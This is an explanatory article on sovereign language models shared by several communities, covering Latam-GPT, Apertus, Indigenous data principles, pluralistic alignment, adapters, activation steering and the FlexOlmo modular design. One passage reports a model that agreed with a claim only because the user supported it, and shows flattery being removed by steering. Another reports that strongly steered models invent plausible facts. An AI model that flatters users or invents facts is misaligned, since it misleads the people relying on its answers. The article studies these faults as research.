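# Sovereign AI systems shared by several communities, and the right not to take part

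## Language models, communities and the meaning of sovereignty

A sovereign language model is one whose users, rather than an outside vendor, control its data, weights, hardware and rules to some stated degree. Governments mostly use the phrase for national projects that they hope will make them less dependent on American and Chinese technology companies. Indigenous peoples make a related claim against governments as well as companies, and they made it about archives and health records long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence.

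A community here is a group, such as a people, a language group, a congregation or a cooperative, that has shared norms and some recognised way of making its own decisions. Training a large model costs more than most communities can pay, so several may end up sharing one. Yet their members disagree about what the model should say and know, and some people will not want to take part at all.

### What a language model consists of

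A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, called training data, which they split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After training, the weights hold a compressed and imperfect record of the grammar, facts, manners and prejudices in the text, but nobody can point to the place in them where a particular story is stored.

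This first, costly stage produces a base model, which developers can adapt. They may continue the same training on further text, or fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, to change how it responds. A cheaper method is to add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a base model for one purpose and that its owner can later remove. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) describes how adapters could fit one shared model to Argentine slang or Chilean health paperwork in days instead of months. It warns that an adapted model keeps the base model's way of splitting up text and its cultural biases.

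Running a trained model also requires hardware. Each weight usually takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of processor memory just to load. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, is this size, and a copy of its model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, gives the same figure and recommends several high-memory processors. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good desktop graphics card can hold. People without the machines can rent them from a cloud company or send their questions over the internet to a model that someone else runs. Whoever runs that model can read the questions, change the model or shut it down.

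### Control, layer by layer

There is no shared definition of AI sovereignty, as Levy Daniel (2026), in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, points out, and people use the term for ideas that are incompatible. It becomes more exact when split into five layers:

- data: who decides what text goes in, and who keeps the copies;
- weights: who has the file, and who may copy or change it;
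- computing: who owns the machines;
- rules of behaviour: who decides what the model refuses and how it talks about contested things;
- legal jurisdiction: whose courts can order an operator to hand over data or shut down.

A community or institution can have the data, the model weights or the hardware without having the others. For example, a university can download a model's weights but lack the hardware to run them, and a people can own every recording of its language but have no model.

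Jurisdiction is the easiest layer to overlook. Tom Barraclough of the Brainbox Institute, a New Zealand think tank, argues that a model hosted overseas is not sovereign, citing the CLOUD Act. This 2018 law lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even when the servers are abroad. Hosting a model in a domestic data centre is therefore not enough to make it sovereign if the data centre's owner is American.

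Latam-GPT shows how uneven sovereignty can be across the layers of a system. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, which is backed by some 65 institutions from 15 countries, and launched the model on 10 February 2026. CENIA took Llama 3.1, a base model from the American company Meta, and continued its training on about 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English, "with a significant portion" of the data from Latin American countries, according to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). Meta has reported using more than 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3.1, so CENIA added at most one token of regional text for every fifty that Meta used. That ratio probably understates CENIA's influence, because text used late in training tends to affect a model more than its share of the tokens would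 suggest. Still, the base model is Meta's, and the model card on Hugging Face states that use of Latam-GPT is subject to Meta's licence.

The computers used for Latam-GPT also belong to others. In La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026), Amazon's regional technology manager credits his company's cloud with cutting the training time from 25 days to 9. The model now runs on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT con US$ 250.000 en créditos* reports a memorandum of 29 October 2026 under which Microsoft gives CENIA US$250,000 in Azure credits, usable until February 2027. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not specify the licence terms on which third parties may modify or reuse the model. According to Levy Daniel, Copuchat, a public chatbot the team built to collect training data, depends on OpenAI's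 API.

CENIA does hold the regional corpus and the fine-tuning. It has published the weights, and the project's account, LatamGPT, shows an update dated 8 June 2026. According to the model card, the corpus itself would be released later. Levy Daniel criticizes the launch for presenting the result as sovereignty and barely mentioning the borrowed parts, and her criticism seems fair. She does not fault CENIA for borrowing, since building from nothing is very expensive.

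Switzerland took the expensive route of training its own model, Apertus. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the national supercomputing centre on the centre's Alps machine in Lugano. Anyone can inspect the training data, code, weights, methods and alignment principles, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*. The developers also try to respect the opt-outs of people who do not want their text in the data. Version 1.5 came out in July 2026 and handles images and sound as well as text. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus for an internal service that translates sensitive government documents, and that Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs it on a machine in its own newsroom. Bajour therefore controls both the weights and the computing it uses for its work.

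That independence means accepting lower quality. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. Version 2.0 is in training, with release planned for 2027.

Te Pā Tūwatawata is a decentralised storage network, not a language model, that the Māori data organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga designed for iwi (tribes), hapū (sub-tribes), marae (communal meeting places) and other organisations. At its launch, principal advisor Erena Mikaere told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the network encrypts everything and that only the group that deposits a file has the keys to read it. Several iwi had already asked about using it for their archives. Mikaere calls storage the most foundational layer because it determines who holds data and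 who can access it. She has a point about future recordings but, as she says herself, others already hold many of the old audio and video files. Large commercial models also already answer questions about the Māori world, not always truthfully, and an encrypted archive cannot correct those answers.

| Layer | Latam-GPT | Apertus | Te Pā Tūwatawata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Regional corpus with CENIA and partners, release promised; base data with Meta | Documented and open to inspection | Each depositing group holds its own keys |
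| Weights | Published, under Meta's licence | Published by the Swiss team | None |
| Computing | Amazon for training, Microsoft for running | Swiss public supercomputer for training; users' own machines or hosting firms for running | The network itself |
| Rules of behaviour | CENIA's fine-tuning, plus whatever each deployer adds | Published principles, which anyone running the model can change | No model; depositors decide who may read |
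| Jurisdiction | Chile, and the United States through its suppliers | Switzerland for development; elsewhere, the operator's country | New Zealand |
| State in late 2026 | Running on credits that end in February 2027 | Version 1.5 in use, 2.0 in training | Open to depositors since its launch |

### States and communities

Brookings defines sovereign AI as a country's or region's control over its AI systems so that they fit its strategic interests, laws, culture and security. Community sovereignty is the authority of a people or other group over its own information and how systems use it, and this authority may conflict with the state's. If a ministry moves a First Nation's health records from an American cloud to a Canadian one, the state gains control over the records without giving the Nation any more.

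Canada's national strategy, AI for All, treats sovereignty largely as a matter of computing, data, talent and infrastructure. OpenCanada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* argues that First Nations have been asking for decades who holds authority over information, and that their claim has different legal and historical roots from Ottawa's concern about foreign cloud services. A system could become very good at generating text about Indigenous peoples even if they had hardly any say over the material it draws on.

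Secure access is nonetheless one reason to consider a national or regional model. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, says that nobody guarantees Switzerland access to foreign AI. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* gives the prominent example of Anthropic blocking its model Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls. A foreign company cannot switch off weights stored on a user's own disk. This is also true of downloaded copies of Latam-GPT, though few institutions in the region have the machines to run one.

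Sovereignty also involves attention to local needs. According to the Latam-GPT team, Spanish makes up about 4 per cent of the data behind large models and Portuguese about 2 per cent. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, gives the example of a Latin American school system that asks a foreign model for a historical figure and gets George Washington. He does not think the region can wait for distant companies to ask what it needs. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, sees the larger benefit in training people and in the research networks, since the initial budget of roughly $550,000 cannot compete with the billions large companies spend.

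The evidence that local training gives better local answers is thin. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's manager, told La Tercera (*LatamGPT*) that Latam-GPT is weaker at complex reasoning but more accurate about Latin American culture, literature and public policy. That is the developer's own account. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* tested cultural knowledge and found that PatagonIA, a different model that specialises in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general-purpose models. GPT-4.1-mini, one of these, scored 81.5 in Latin American Spanish, the larger Mistral-large scored 85.4, and larger models generally did better across the test. PatagonIA's result means that the advantage of regional data needs proof, though it does not show how well Latam-GPT performs. The argument from access is stronger, because it holds even for a model that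 is somewhat worse.

One objection to a national model is that it moves authority over language from companies to the state. Public officials have to choose which spelling is standard, which account of a civil war counts as neutral and which topics the model should not discuss. A people whose language the state once suppressed has little reason to feel safer with a ministry in charge of the model than with a company. Barraclough (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, worries that content moderation in line with a government's views threatens free expression, and that in New Zealand it would also affect the Māori language and treaty settlements.

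Open publication partly answers the objection. Anyone who dislikes how Apertus behaves can inspect how its makers produced that behavior and train a different version, which is more than most commercial vendors allow. But most people use a model as released, and the public body still decides which communities to include first. AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* (2026) reports that Latam-GPT works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, with Indigenous languages to be added in later stages. CENIA's general manager expects it to take at least a decade to represent the region's full diversity.

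Barraclough proposes treating sovereign AI as horizontal layers, each with several owners, rather than as one government-run column. Many separate systems could then draw on some or all of the layers. He lists a dozen things that a single government-run project would have to line up, including talent, consent, energy, moderation and legal liability, and he thinks they "can almost certainly never be aligned". Under his proposal, an iwi might keep its own archive, rent time on a public computer, fine-tune an open base model and write its own rules. A hospital could use the same computer and base model without sharing anything else with the iwi.

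This spreads the cost and leaves far fewer things on which everyone must agree, but some remain. Someone has to allot time on the shared computer, and any biases in the common base model pass to every system built on it. Barraclough also concedes that nobody has properly tested how far fine-tuning can go in New Zealand, and much of his plan depends on that.

### What Indigenous communities ask for

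If layers are to have many owners, a community needs to define what its ownership includes. First Nations in Canada have done this with the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a Nation owns its collective knowledge and data, controls how others gather and use them, can access them wherever they are held, and has physical control of them to protect its ownership. Each First Nation applies the principles according to its own worldview and protocols. The principles are specific to First Nations and do not represent Inuit or Métis approaches.

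The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous peoples worldwide in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, work with Indigenous data should benefit the people concerned and respect their authority over it. Those who use the data must also account for how they use it and put those people's rights and wellbeing first.

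Possession is the most concrete of these demands, and the Wiikwemkoong First Nation in Ontario has acted on it. According to AP's *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center*, this community of about 4,000 people has built a data centre the size of a single-car garage and is moving its files there from a Microsoft facility in Toronto. The four racks of servers hold recordings of people speaking their own language, residents' health data and security camera footage. The Nation controls its data and storage without having a language model. It also now holds sensitive records about its members, whose wishes may differ from those of their leaders. Other Nations may prefer a regional centre under Indigenous governance, or even a commercial cloud on negotiated terms. OpenCanada counts all of these as possible forms of possession, provided the Nation itself makes the choice.

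Possession also raises questions of consent. A speaker who recorded an oral history for a language programme agreed to its use in that programme. That permission does not automatically cover training a model, whose later uses the speaker could not have foreseen.

In late November 2026, Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist, presented a specification for developers that is the most detailed attempt so far to turn such principles into engineering. *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) explains that it contains 80 mandatory requirements and sorts Māori data into three classes. Data that are noa, or free of restriction, may go into an AI system. For tapu data, the developer must first consult the kaitiaki, or guardians. Rāhui data are too sacred for any AI system and must stay offline under the relevant Māori authority. The work is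 at an early stage, so it shows what a developer could promise but not yet what one has delivered. The rāhui class is the important one for a shared model, because it requires that the data be left out entirely, whatever terms of use the developer offers.

### Three communities and one model

In a hypothetical example, three communities share one language model. Community A has 600 members, B has 300 and C has 100. C restricts who may hear its funeral songs.

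Suppose a pupil in A asks the model how people mourn. A wants a frank and full answer, B wants one that fits its own teaching, and C wants the model to say nothing about the songs. How one model can serve all three is partly a technical question of whether the same weights can give different answers to different communities, or whether each community needs its own part of the model.

Who steers a shared model is a political question, and better engineering cannot settle which voting rule is fair. In a group of three communities with 1,000 members, community A might have 600 members, and B and C 400 between them. If everyone votes as an individual, A wins whenever its members vote together. If each community has one vote, B and C can overrule A despite having fewer members.

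The remaining question is who may opt out, and of what. When Latam-GPT appeared, Luis Chiruzzo, a Uruguayan engineering professor outside the project, told AP that "at the very least, everyone is included in the training". He meant this as reassurance, and it may well reassure speakers who were left out of earlier models. But C wants its songs kept out of the training, and a single member of C may want to stay out of the model altogether, or to use it when the elders would rather nobody did. Even if the model answered every question about funerals exactly as C asked, an old recording of the songs could still be in its training data.

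## How one model can answer differently to several communities

Developers usually teach a language model how to respond by collecting people's ratings of its answers and adjusting its weights to favour the kinds of answers that score well overall. On contested matters this favours the most common view among the raters, so community A, with 600 members, would usually outweigh B and C. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make a model reflect several value systems instead of one averaged set of preferences.

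### Three senses of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave three definitions of a pluralistic model that researchers still use. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when directed to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as members of a target population would.

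Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional sense as a formula:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y is a possible answer and g is a group of people. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the right side is the share of the group that gives it. How far the model falls short is then a distance between two distributions. One common measure is total variation distance:

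TV = ½ Σ |P_M(y) − P_H(y)|

This adds up the differences over all possible answers and halves the total. The result is 0 when the shares match exactly, and 1 when the model gives only answers that nobody in the group would give.

Suppose a pupil asks whether a visitor may record the songs at a funeral, and the members' own answers divide like this (the figures are invented):

| Answer | A (600 members) | B (300) | C (100) | All 1,000 |
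|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 30% | 5% | 51.5% |
| Only if the family agrees | 20% | 50% | 15% | 28.5% |
| No | 10% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

An Overton-pluralistic model would give all three answers and the reasons for each, but the pupil might not learn which is most common. A steerable model told to answer as C would answer no and give C's reasons. A distributional model matched to the whole population would answer yes to about half the pupils who asked, "only if the family agrees" to 28.5 per cent and no to the rest.

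That last model has a distance of 0 from the population as a whole, but 0.185 from A, 0.215 from B and 0.6 from C. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme hypothetical case, in which two groups of equal size choose an option 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the time and a model swaps the two rates. The model's overall average is correct, at 50 per cent, but its rate for each group is wrong by 0.6. A claim that a model matches "the population" therefore means little to a small community until someone checks the match for that community separately.

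The definitions fit C's request badly, because C wants the songs themselves left out of every answer. A model that matched frequencies might withhold the words of a song only one time in ten, in proportion to C's share of the population, so a pupil who was refused could get them by asking again. An Overton answer could mention that C restricts its songs, but it would leave out the words only if whoever decides which answers are reasonable excluded reciting them. If the model is steered according to who is asking, and C's rules apply only to C's members, a pupil in A can still hear everything. C's restriction therefore has to be part of the shared floor, meaning the rules that bind every community using a common model, while the answers B wants, which fit its own teaching, can be given to B's members alone.

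### Written instructions

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of changing a model's behaviour by where they act. A developer can change the input text, the weights, the model's internal state while it runs, or the procedure that picks the output words. Written instructions, adapters and activation steering, which act on the first three respectively, are the main options for communities that share one base model.

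Written instructions are the simplest. The operator puts a passage of ordinary text, called a system prompt, in front of every user's question. For C it might read:

> Community C restricts who may hear its funeral songs. Do not quote, translate, summarise or imitate them for any user. If someone asks, explain that C shares the songs only with people it has chosen, and suggest speaking to C's elders. You may describe what C has made public about its funerals. If C's members disagree about a custom, say so.

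How C would arrive at such a text is a political matter. The passage affects the probability of each next token, as any other text in the model's input does, but nothing forces the model to comply with it.

Even a short instruction can substantially shift a model's stated values. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) presented eleven models with 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. The models' endorsement of the restrictions differed substantially depending on whether the prompt cast them as defenders of individual rights or of government authority. Endorsement also varied with the language of the question, most of all for GPT-3.5, an old model, which averaged 2.82 out of 5 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. If B and C write to a shared model in different languages, it may express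 different values to each before either has written a rule.

Strict prohibitions are harder to enforce through the prompt. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex that ordinary models answer but that an operator might want refused when the user is a child. When they wrote a ban on one of these categories into the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refused 76.7 per cent of the requests the ban covered. This fell to 62 per cent with two bans and 44.5 per cent with four. The model also refused between 10 and 14 per cent of the requests that the bans did not cover.

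A shared model would have to be given the rules of several communities at once, so this decline is a serious problem. The test used a small model, and larger ones follow written instructions more reliably, but C would hardly regard its songs as restricted if the model recited them to even one pupil in twenty. Long conversations may add to the difficulty. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, cites evidence that models drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns.

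Instructions also have a limited effect on how many viewpoints a small model presents. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measured how well responses covered a list of perspectives on each of 2,000 social situations. Qwen2.5, a model with 3 billion weights, averaged 16.6 for coverage with a plain prompt and 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training that rewarded coverage, it averaged 46.7 without any such request. However, the lists came from a dataset of perspectives written by a machine and reviewed by people, so a viewpoint that both left out would not have counted as missing from a response.

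### Adapters

In the most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the developer leaves a large table of weights W as it is and trains two much smaller tables whose product is added to it:

W' = W + BA

B and A are the usual names for the small tables and do not refer to communities A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so each holds 65,536 weights. Together they add 131,072 weights, or 0.78 per cent of the number in W, and removing them leaves W unchanged. Everything the adapter contributes at this point in the model has to pass through 16 numbers, which is enough to teach the model a manner of answering or a rule but can be too few for a large body of new knowledge.

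A full adapter contains such pairs for many of the model's tables. Each adapter that Peng and colleagues trained had 33.6 million weights, about 0.4 per cent of the 8 billion in the base model. An adapter of that size takes up about 67 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model. A server can therefore keep one base model in memory and store separate adapters for hundreds of communities.

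These adapters were also much more dependable than written bans. They were trained on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer. They refused at least 98 per cent of the banned requests, however many bans were active, and wrongly refused 6 to 7 per cent of the others. Peng and colleagues did slightly better with control tokens, which are between a prompt and an adapter. For each ban they trained up to five strings of numbers, which the operator places in front of the question as if they were words. With five per ban, the model refused at least 99.8 per cent of the requests it should have and wrongly refused between 1.8 and 4.3 per cent of the rest. Both methods need a few hundred examples, and anyone who prepares examples of forbidden questions about C's songs would have to be someone C trusts with the subject.

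Fine-tuning, including with adapters, which need less computing, can also bring a model closer to a population's spread of opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a small Llama model on 70 per cent of a set of 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. It measured the result with Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the answers are, so confusing "top priority" with "important" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "should not be done". The average distance was 0.22 for the original model across the whole set, and 0.13 for the trained model on questions it had not seen. Adjusting how freely the original model varied its answers, without any training, reduced the distance to 0.17.

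The training was more likely to carry over to a new topic if that topic was closely related to the old ones. It also had side effects that were hard to predict from the task. For example, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively. A community that trains an adapter on questions about funerals should therefore also test it on unrelated topics, such as homework and recipes.

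### Activation steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activation steering adds another list of the same length, a steering vector, to these activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. To compute v, a developer writes pairs of texts that differ as far as possible in one respect only, such as a description of mourning in B's manner and the same description in a neutral one. The developer runs both through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and takes the average for the first kind of text minus the average for the second:

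v = mean h(B's manner) − mean h(neutral)

The result is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding it moves the output towards B's manner, subtracting it moves the output away from it, and setting α to 0 restores the original model.

Miehling and colleagues demonstrate the technique on flattery. They computed a vector from answers that echoed the user's opinion and answers that did not, then subtracted it inside an older Llama model. Before the change, the model agreed with a claim about language research because the user had said she supported it. Afterwards, it replied that there was no consensus.

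The main practical question is how strongly one can steer a model. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested this on free-form text. It computed steering vectors from 100 pairs of texts for each property and applied them at strengths from −5 to 5 while thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarised messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors controlled topic, sentiment and readability well. On news articles, a Llama model with one billion parameters had an average sentiment score of −0.08 without steering, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised the score to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

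Above a steering strength of 2, text quality fell sharply in all the models. They first invented facts that suited the direction of steering, such as happy events that were not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated the same few words. The invented facts are more worrying for a community, because a reader can see that a repetitive answer is broken, while a summary of a funeral with one plausible but fictitious custom would look correct. Braun and colleagues found that steering sentiment, which concerns content, led to more invention than steering readability, which concerns style. This suggests that a vector is safer for matching a community's tone than for representing its beliefs.

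Larger models withstood strong steering better, but they also followed prompts better, so the two methods worked about equally well for them. Combining steering and prompting worked best. In one model with 12 billion weights, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point, but 0.5 was enough when a prompt asked for the same shift. All the texts were in English and software scored them, so the results may not hold for a language with little written material.

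In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what communities need, namely whether pushing a model towards a language also improves its knowledge of the culture in places where people speak it. For each language, they averaged the model's activations over 1,000 sentences and subtracted the average for all the other languages. They added the result to the activations of several multilingual models as the models answered questions about everyday life, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch.

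The benefit was small. Accuracy for a region rose by 1.5 percentage points in the best cases, but the average gain was below half a point, and accuracy fell in some regions. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect, so the language vectors did have an effect, though not a reliably useful one. This may be partly because the method treats a language as a culture. Several Spanish-speaking countries had to share one vector, so the method could not distinguish Mexico from Ecuador. It also cannot distinguish communities A and B if they speak the same language.

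### Testing models on real communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) is the largest test of whether models can follow the norms of particular groups. It gave 17 models 12,149 test items drawn from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. In the basic task, a model reads a profile of a community and a post from it, then tries to pick the reply that the community's votes favoured most. There were four replies on average, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 39 per cent and Grok-4 37 per cent. The smaller Llama 3.1 scored 30 per cent.

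Predicting how opinion divides within a community was even harder. Grok-4's predicted distributions identified the most popular reply most often, in 35 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1's distributions were the closest to the communities' real ones, but its ranking of the replies had almost no relation to the true ranking. A model could produce this pattern by spreading its predictions fairly evenly across the replies, so a community checking its own model should look at the ranking as well as the distance.

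Models were far better at recognising a community than at predicting its preferences. Given a post, the replies and the pattern of votes, GPT-4o identified the right community from a list 84 per cent of the time. It kept 92 per cent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes, so it was mostly recognising topics and vocabulary rather than preferences.

Accuracy was also lower for communities with few subscribers. C is an extreme case, with only 100 members and songs it keeps to itself. Giving the models raw conversations instead of a summary helped, but C would have to disclose more about itself to benefit.

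The results probably understate what a current system could do, since the newest models in the test date from 2025. Reddit is also an imperfect stand-in for a people or a congregation. Anyone can vote, and an upvote may mean that the voter found a reply funny. Lin and Wei also had to estimate the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, because the site publishes only the difference. They suggest adding moderation records and the rules each community enforces, which would be closer to what a community has decided.

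### Cost, auditing and access to the weights

| | Written instructions | Adapter | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the community provides | A page of rules | Hundreds of examples or more | About 100 pairs of contrasting texts |
| Cost of setting up | Writing time | Training on a suitable processor | Running the pairs through the model once |
| Cost of each use | Extra text to process every time | Very little | Very little |
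| What an auditor can read | The rules themselves | The training examples, but not the weights | The pairs of texts, but not the vector |
| Who needs the base weights | Only the operator | Whoever trains and runs the adapter | Whoever computes and applies the vector |

Written instructions are the only one of the three that an elder without technical training can read and correct. But they show only what the operator told the model, not what the model does. The other two need testing with many questions, and the choice of test matters. In the study by Samway and colleagues, none of the eleven models differed significantly from four human judges when picking a number on a scale, but nine did when writing a full answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a related problem with models that make decisions for organisations. In one domain, models had similar accuracy in their final answers even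 though they differed widely in how well their decision process matched an organisation's policy. An auditor for C should therefore ask open questions in many wordings and examine the model's stated reasons as well as its verdict.

A community can give written instructions to a model on a vendor's server, but it must trust the vendor to pass them on unchanged. Some vendors will train an adapter for a customer, but the vendor then usually holds both the adapter and the base model. Activation steering requires access to the model's internal state, which commercial services rarely give. With published weights like those of Apertus or Latam-GPT, a community can use any of these three methods on hardware it controls. It can also keep its adapter on its own disk and withdraw it, as long as the operator has not copied it.

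For C, the sensible choice is probably to combine written rules that its members can read with an adapter or control tokens, loaded for every user, that make the model follow those rules. Even together, these change only the model's behaviour, so if the songs were in the training data, anyone who can run the base model without the adapter can try to extract them.

### Whether a model of a community is a caricature

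Even if the shared model can answer as B or as C on request, critics object that it caricatures each community as a single typical member who holds every typical view, while the real members disagree with each other. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given a group's label can rely on stereotypes, and can exaggerate differences that the people concerned do not report. A model that always answers "no" for C leaves out the 20 members who would allow recordings in some or all cases. If the pupil belongs to C and disagrees with that "no", she may also learn from the model that members like her do not exist.

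Activation steering can caricature a group. The steering vector is the average activation for one group minus the average for a comparison, so it keeps only what differs between the two. Increasing the vector's strength exaggerates those differences. Tests of cultural knowledge have a similar weakness, since a multiple-choice question about the sport that Irish men like most must have one correct answer for the whole country.

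One reply is that the averaged model is worse. In the invented figures above, a model that always answers "no" for C has a total variation distance of 0.2 from C's real opinions, while a model that matches the whole population perfectly has a distance of 0.6. The reply holds as long as most of C agrees. If a question divides C evenly, choosing one side would misrepresent half the community, and the averaged model could easily be closer to C's opinions.

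A better remedy is to apply the distributional sense within the community, so that the model reports that most of C's members would refuse, some would ask the family and a few would say yes. This needs evidence about C, which is scarce for a small group. If 25 of C's 100 members answered a survey and 80 per cent of them said no, the true share could easily be 14 points higher or lower. In a community where everyone knows everyone, neighbours may also guess from published figures which five did not say no. The model could instead report that members differ, without giving numbers.

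Ghosh and colleagues propose changing the display so that the user sees several personas side by side instead of one authoritative voice. For C, these might include an elder who keeps the songs, a young musician and a member who has moved away. This would make disagreement visible, but each persona could itself be a caricature. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have mostly evaluated pluralistic systems with automatic scores, not with the people who use them. Lin and Wei instead describe each individual as a combination of several communities. A small model that they trained on community preferences predicted individuals' survey answers better than the same model did when it was given only a person's demographic details. However, predicting one person's answers well does not establish that a model covers the range of views in that person's community.

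Separating a community's opinions from its decisions also weakens the objection. It is false that all 100 members of C think nobody should record the songs, since 20 would have preferred another rule. C can still have a rule against recording, just as a country can have a speed limit that many drivers dislike. A model can apply C's rule without implying that everyone in C agrees with it. The sample instructions for C allow this by stating the restriction as a rule and requiring the model to mention disagreement about customs.

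This defence works much better for restrictions and procedures than for beliefs. When B asks for answers about death that fit its teaching, the model has to express a view in B's name, and the version of the teaching it chooses can favour one faction over another. Nobody has good evidence yet on how well models handle this. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026, of which 29 met their stricter criteria for naming both an aim and a measured group of people. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a subgroup.

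## Building a shared model from parts that communities own

An adapter cannot remove what the base model has learned, so a community that may later want to withdraw its material needs that material kept in a removable part of the model. In a modular model, each community or institution trains its own removable part, called an expert module, and an operator joins the modules into one system.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released the clearest design of this kind, FlexOlmo, in July 2025. Its designers promise that deleting an owner's module also removes that owner's data.

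### How FlexOlmo works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately and holds much of what the model knows. A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward networks in each layer, the experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Companies mostly use this design to save computing, since only the chosen experts run. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, use it to keep the contributions of different data owners apart. They proceed in four steps:

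1. The organisers train a public model on text that anyone may use. Theirs had 7 billion weights in 32 layers and learned from 1 trillion tokens of web text, which took 512 high-end processors three days.
2. Each data owner downloads this model and gives every layer a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public one. The owner freezes the public expert and the attention part, so that their weights cannot change, and trains only the copy. The data never leave the owner's machines.
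3. The owner also trains one row of numbers per layer for the router, which describes the kind of text the new module is good at.
4. The organisers collect the modules, put them side by side in each layer and stack the rows into a table. The combined model then works without further training.

Every owner trains their module alongside the same frozen public model, so modules can work together even if they have never been combined before. In a smaller test with four experts, a version that was not trained this way averaged 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the complete method.

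For each token, a layer computes:

r(x) = W_r x

y = Σ softmax(r(x)_i) · M_i(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Here x is the token's activation at that layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and W_r is the table of stacked rows. Multiplying W_r by x gives one score per expert, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights. M_i(x) is the output of expert i, and its weight sets how much it contributes to the sum of the outputs.

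Suppose communities A, B and C each contribute a module and k is 2. For a word in a question about mourning, the scores are 3 for B's module, 2 for the public one, 1 for A's and 0 for C's. B's module and the public one run, and B's output gets about 2.7 times the weight of the public module's, because softmax weights grow exponentially with the scores. If C leaves, the operator deletes C's module and its row in each layer, and the same two modules still rank highest for this word.

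An existing program turns 1,000 of an owner's documents into lists of numbers that reflect their subjects. The owner's row starts as the average of these lists, and training then adjusts it. The owner can compare its module only with the public one, not with other owners' modules, so Shi and colleagues subtract a little from the score of each owner's module. The router therefore selects an owner's module over the public one only if its original score is higher by a margin.

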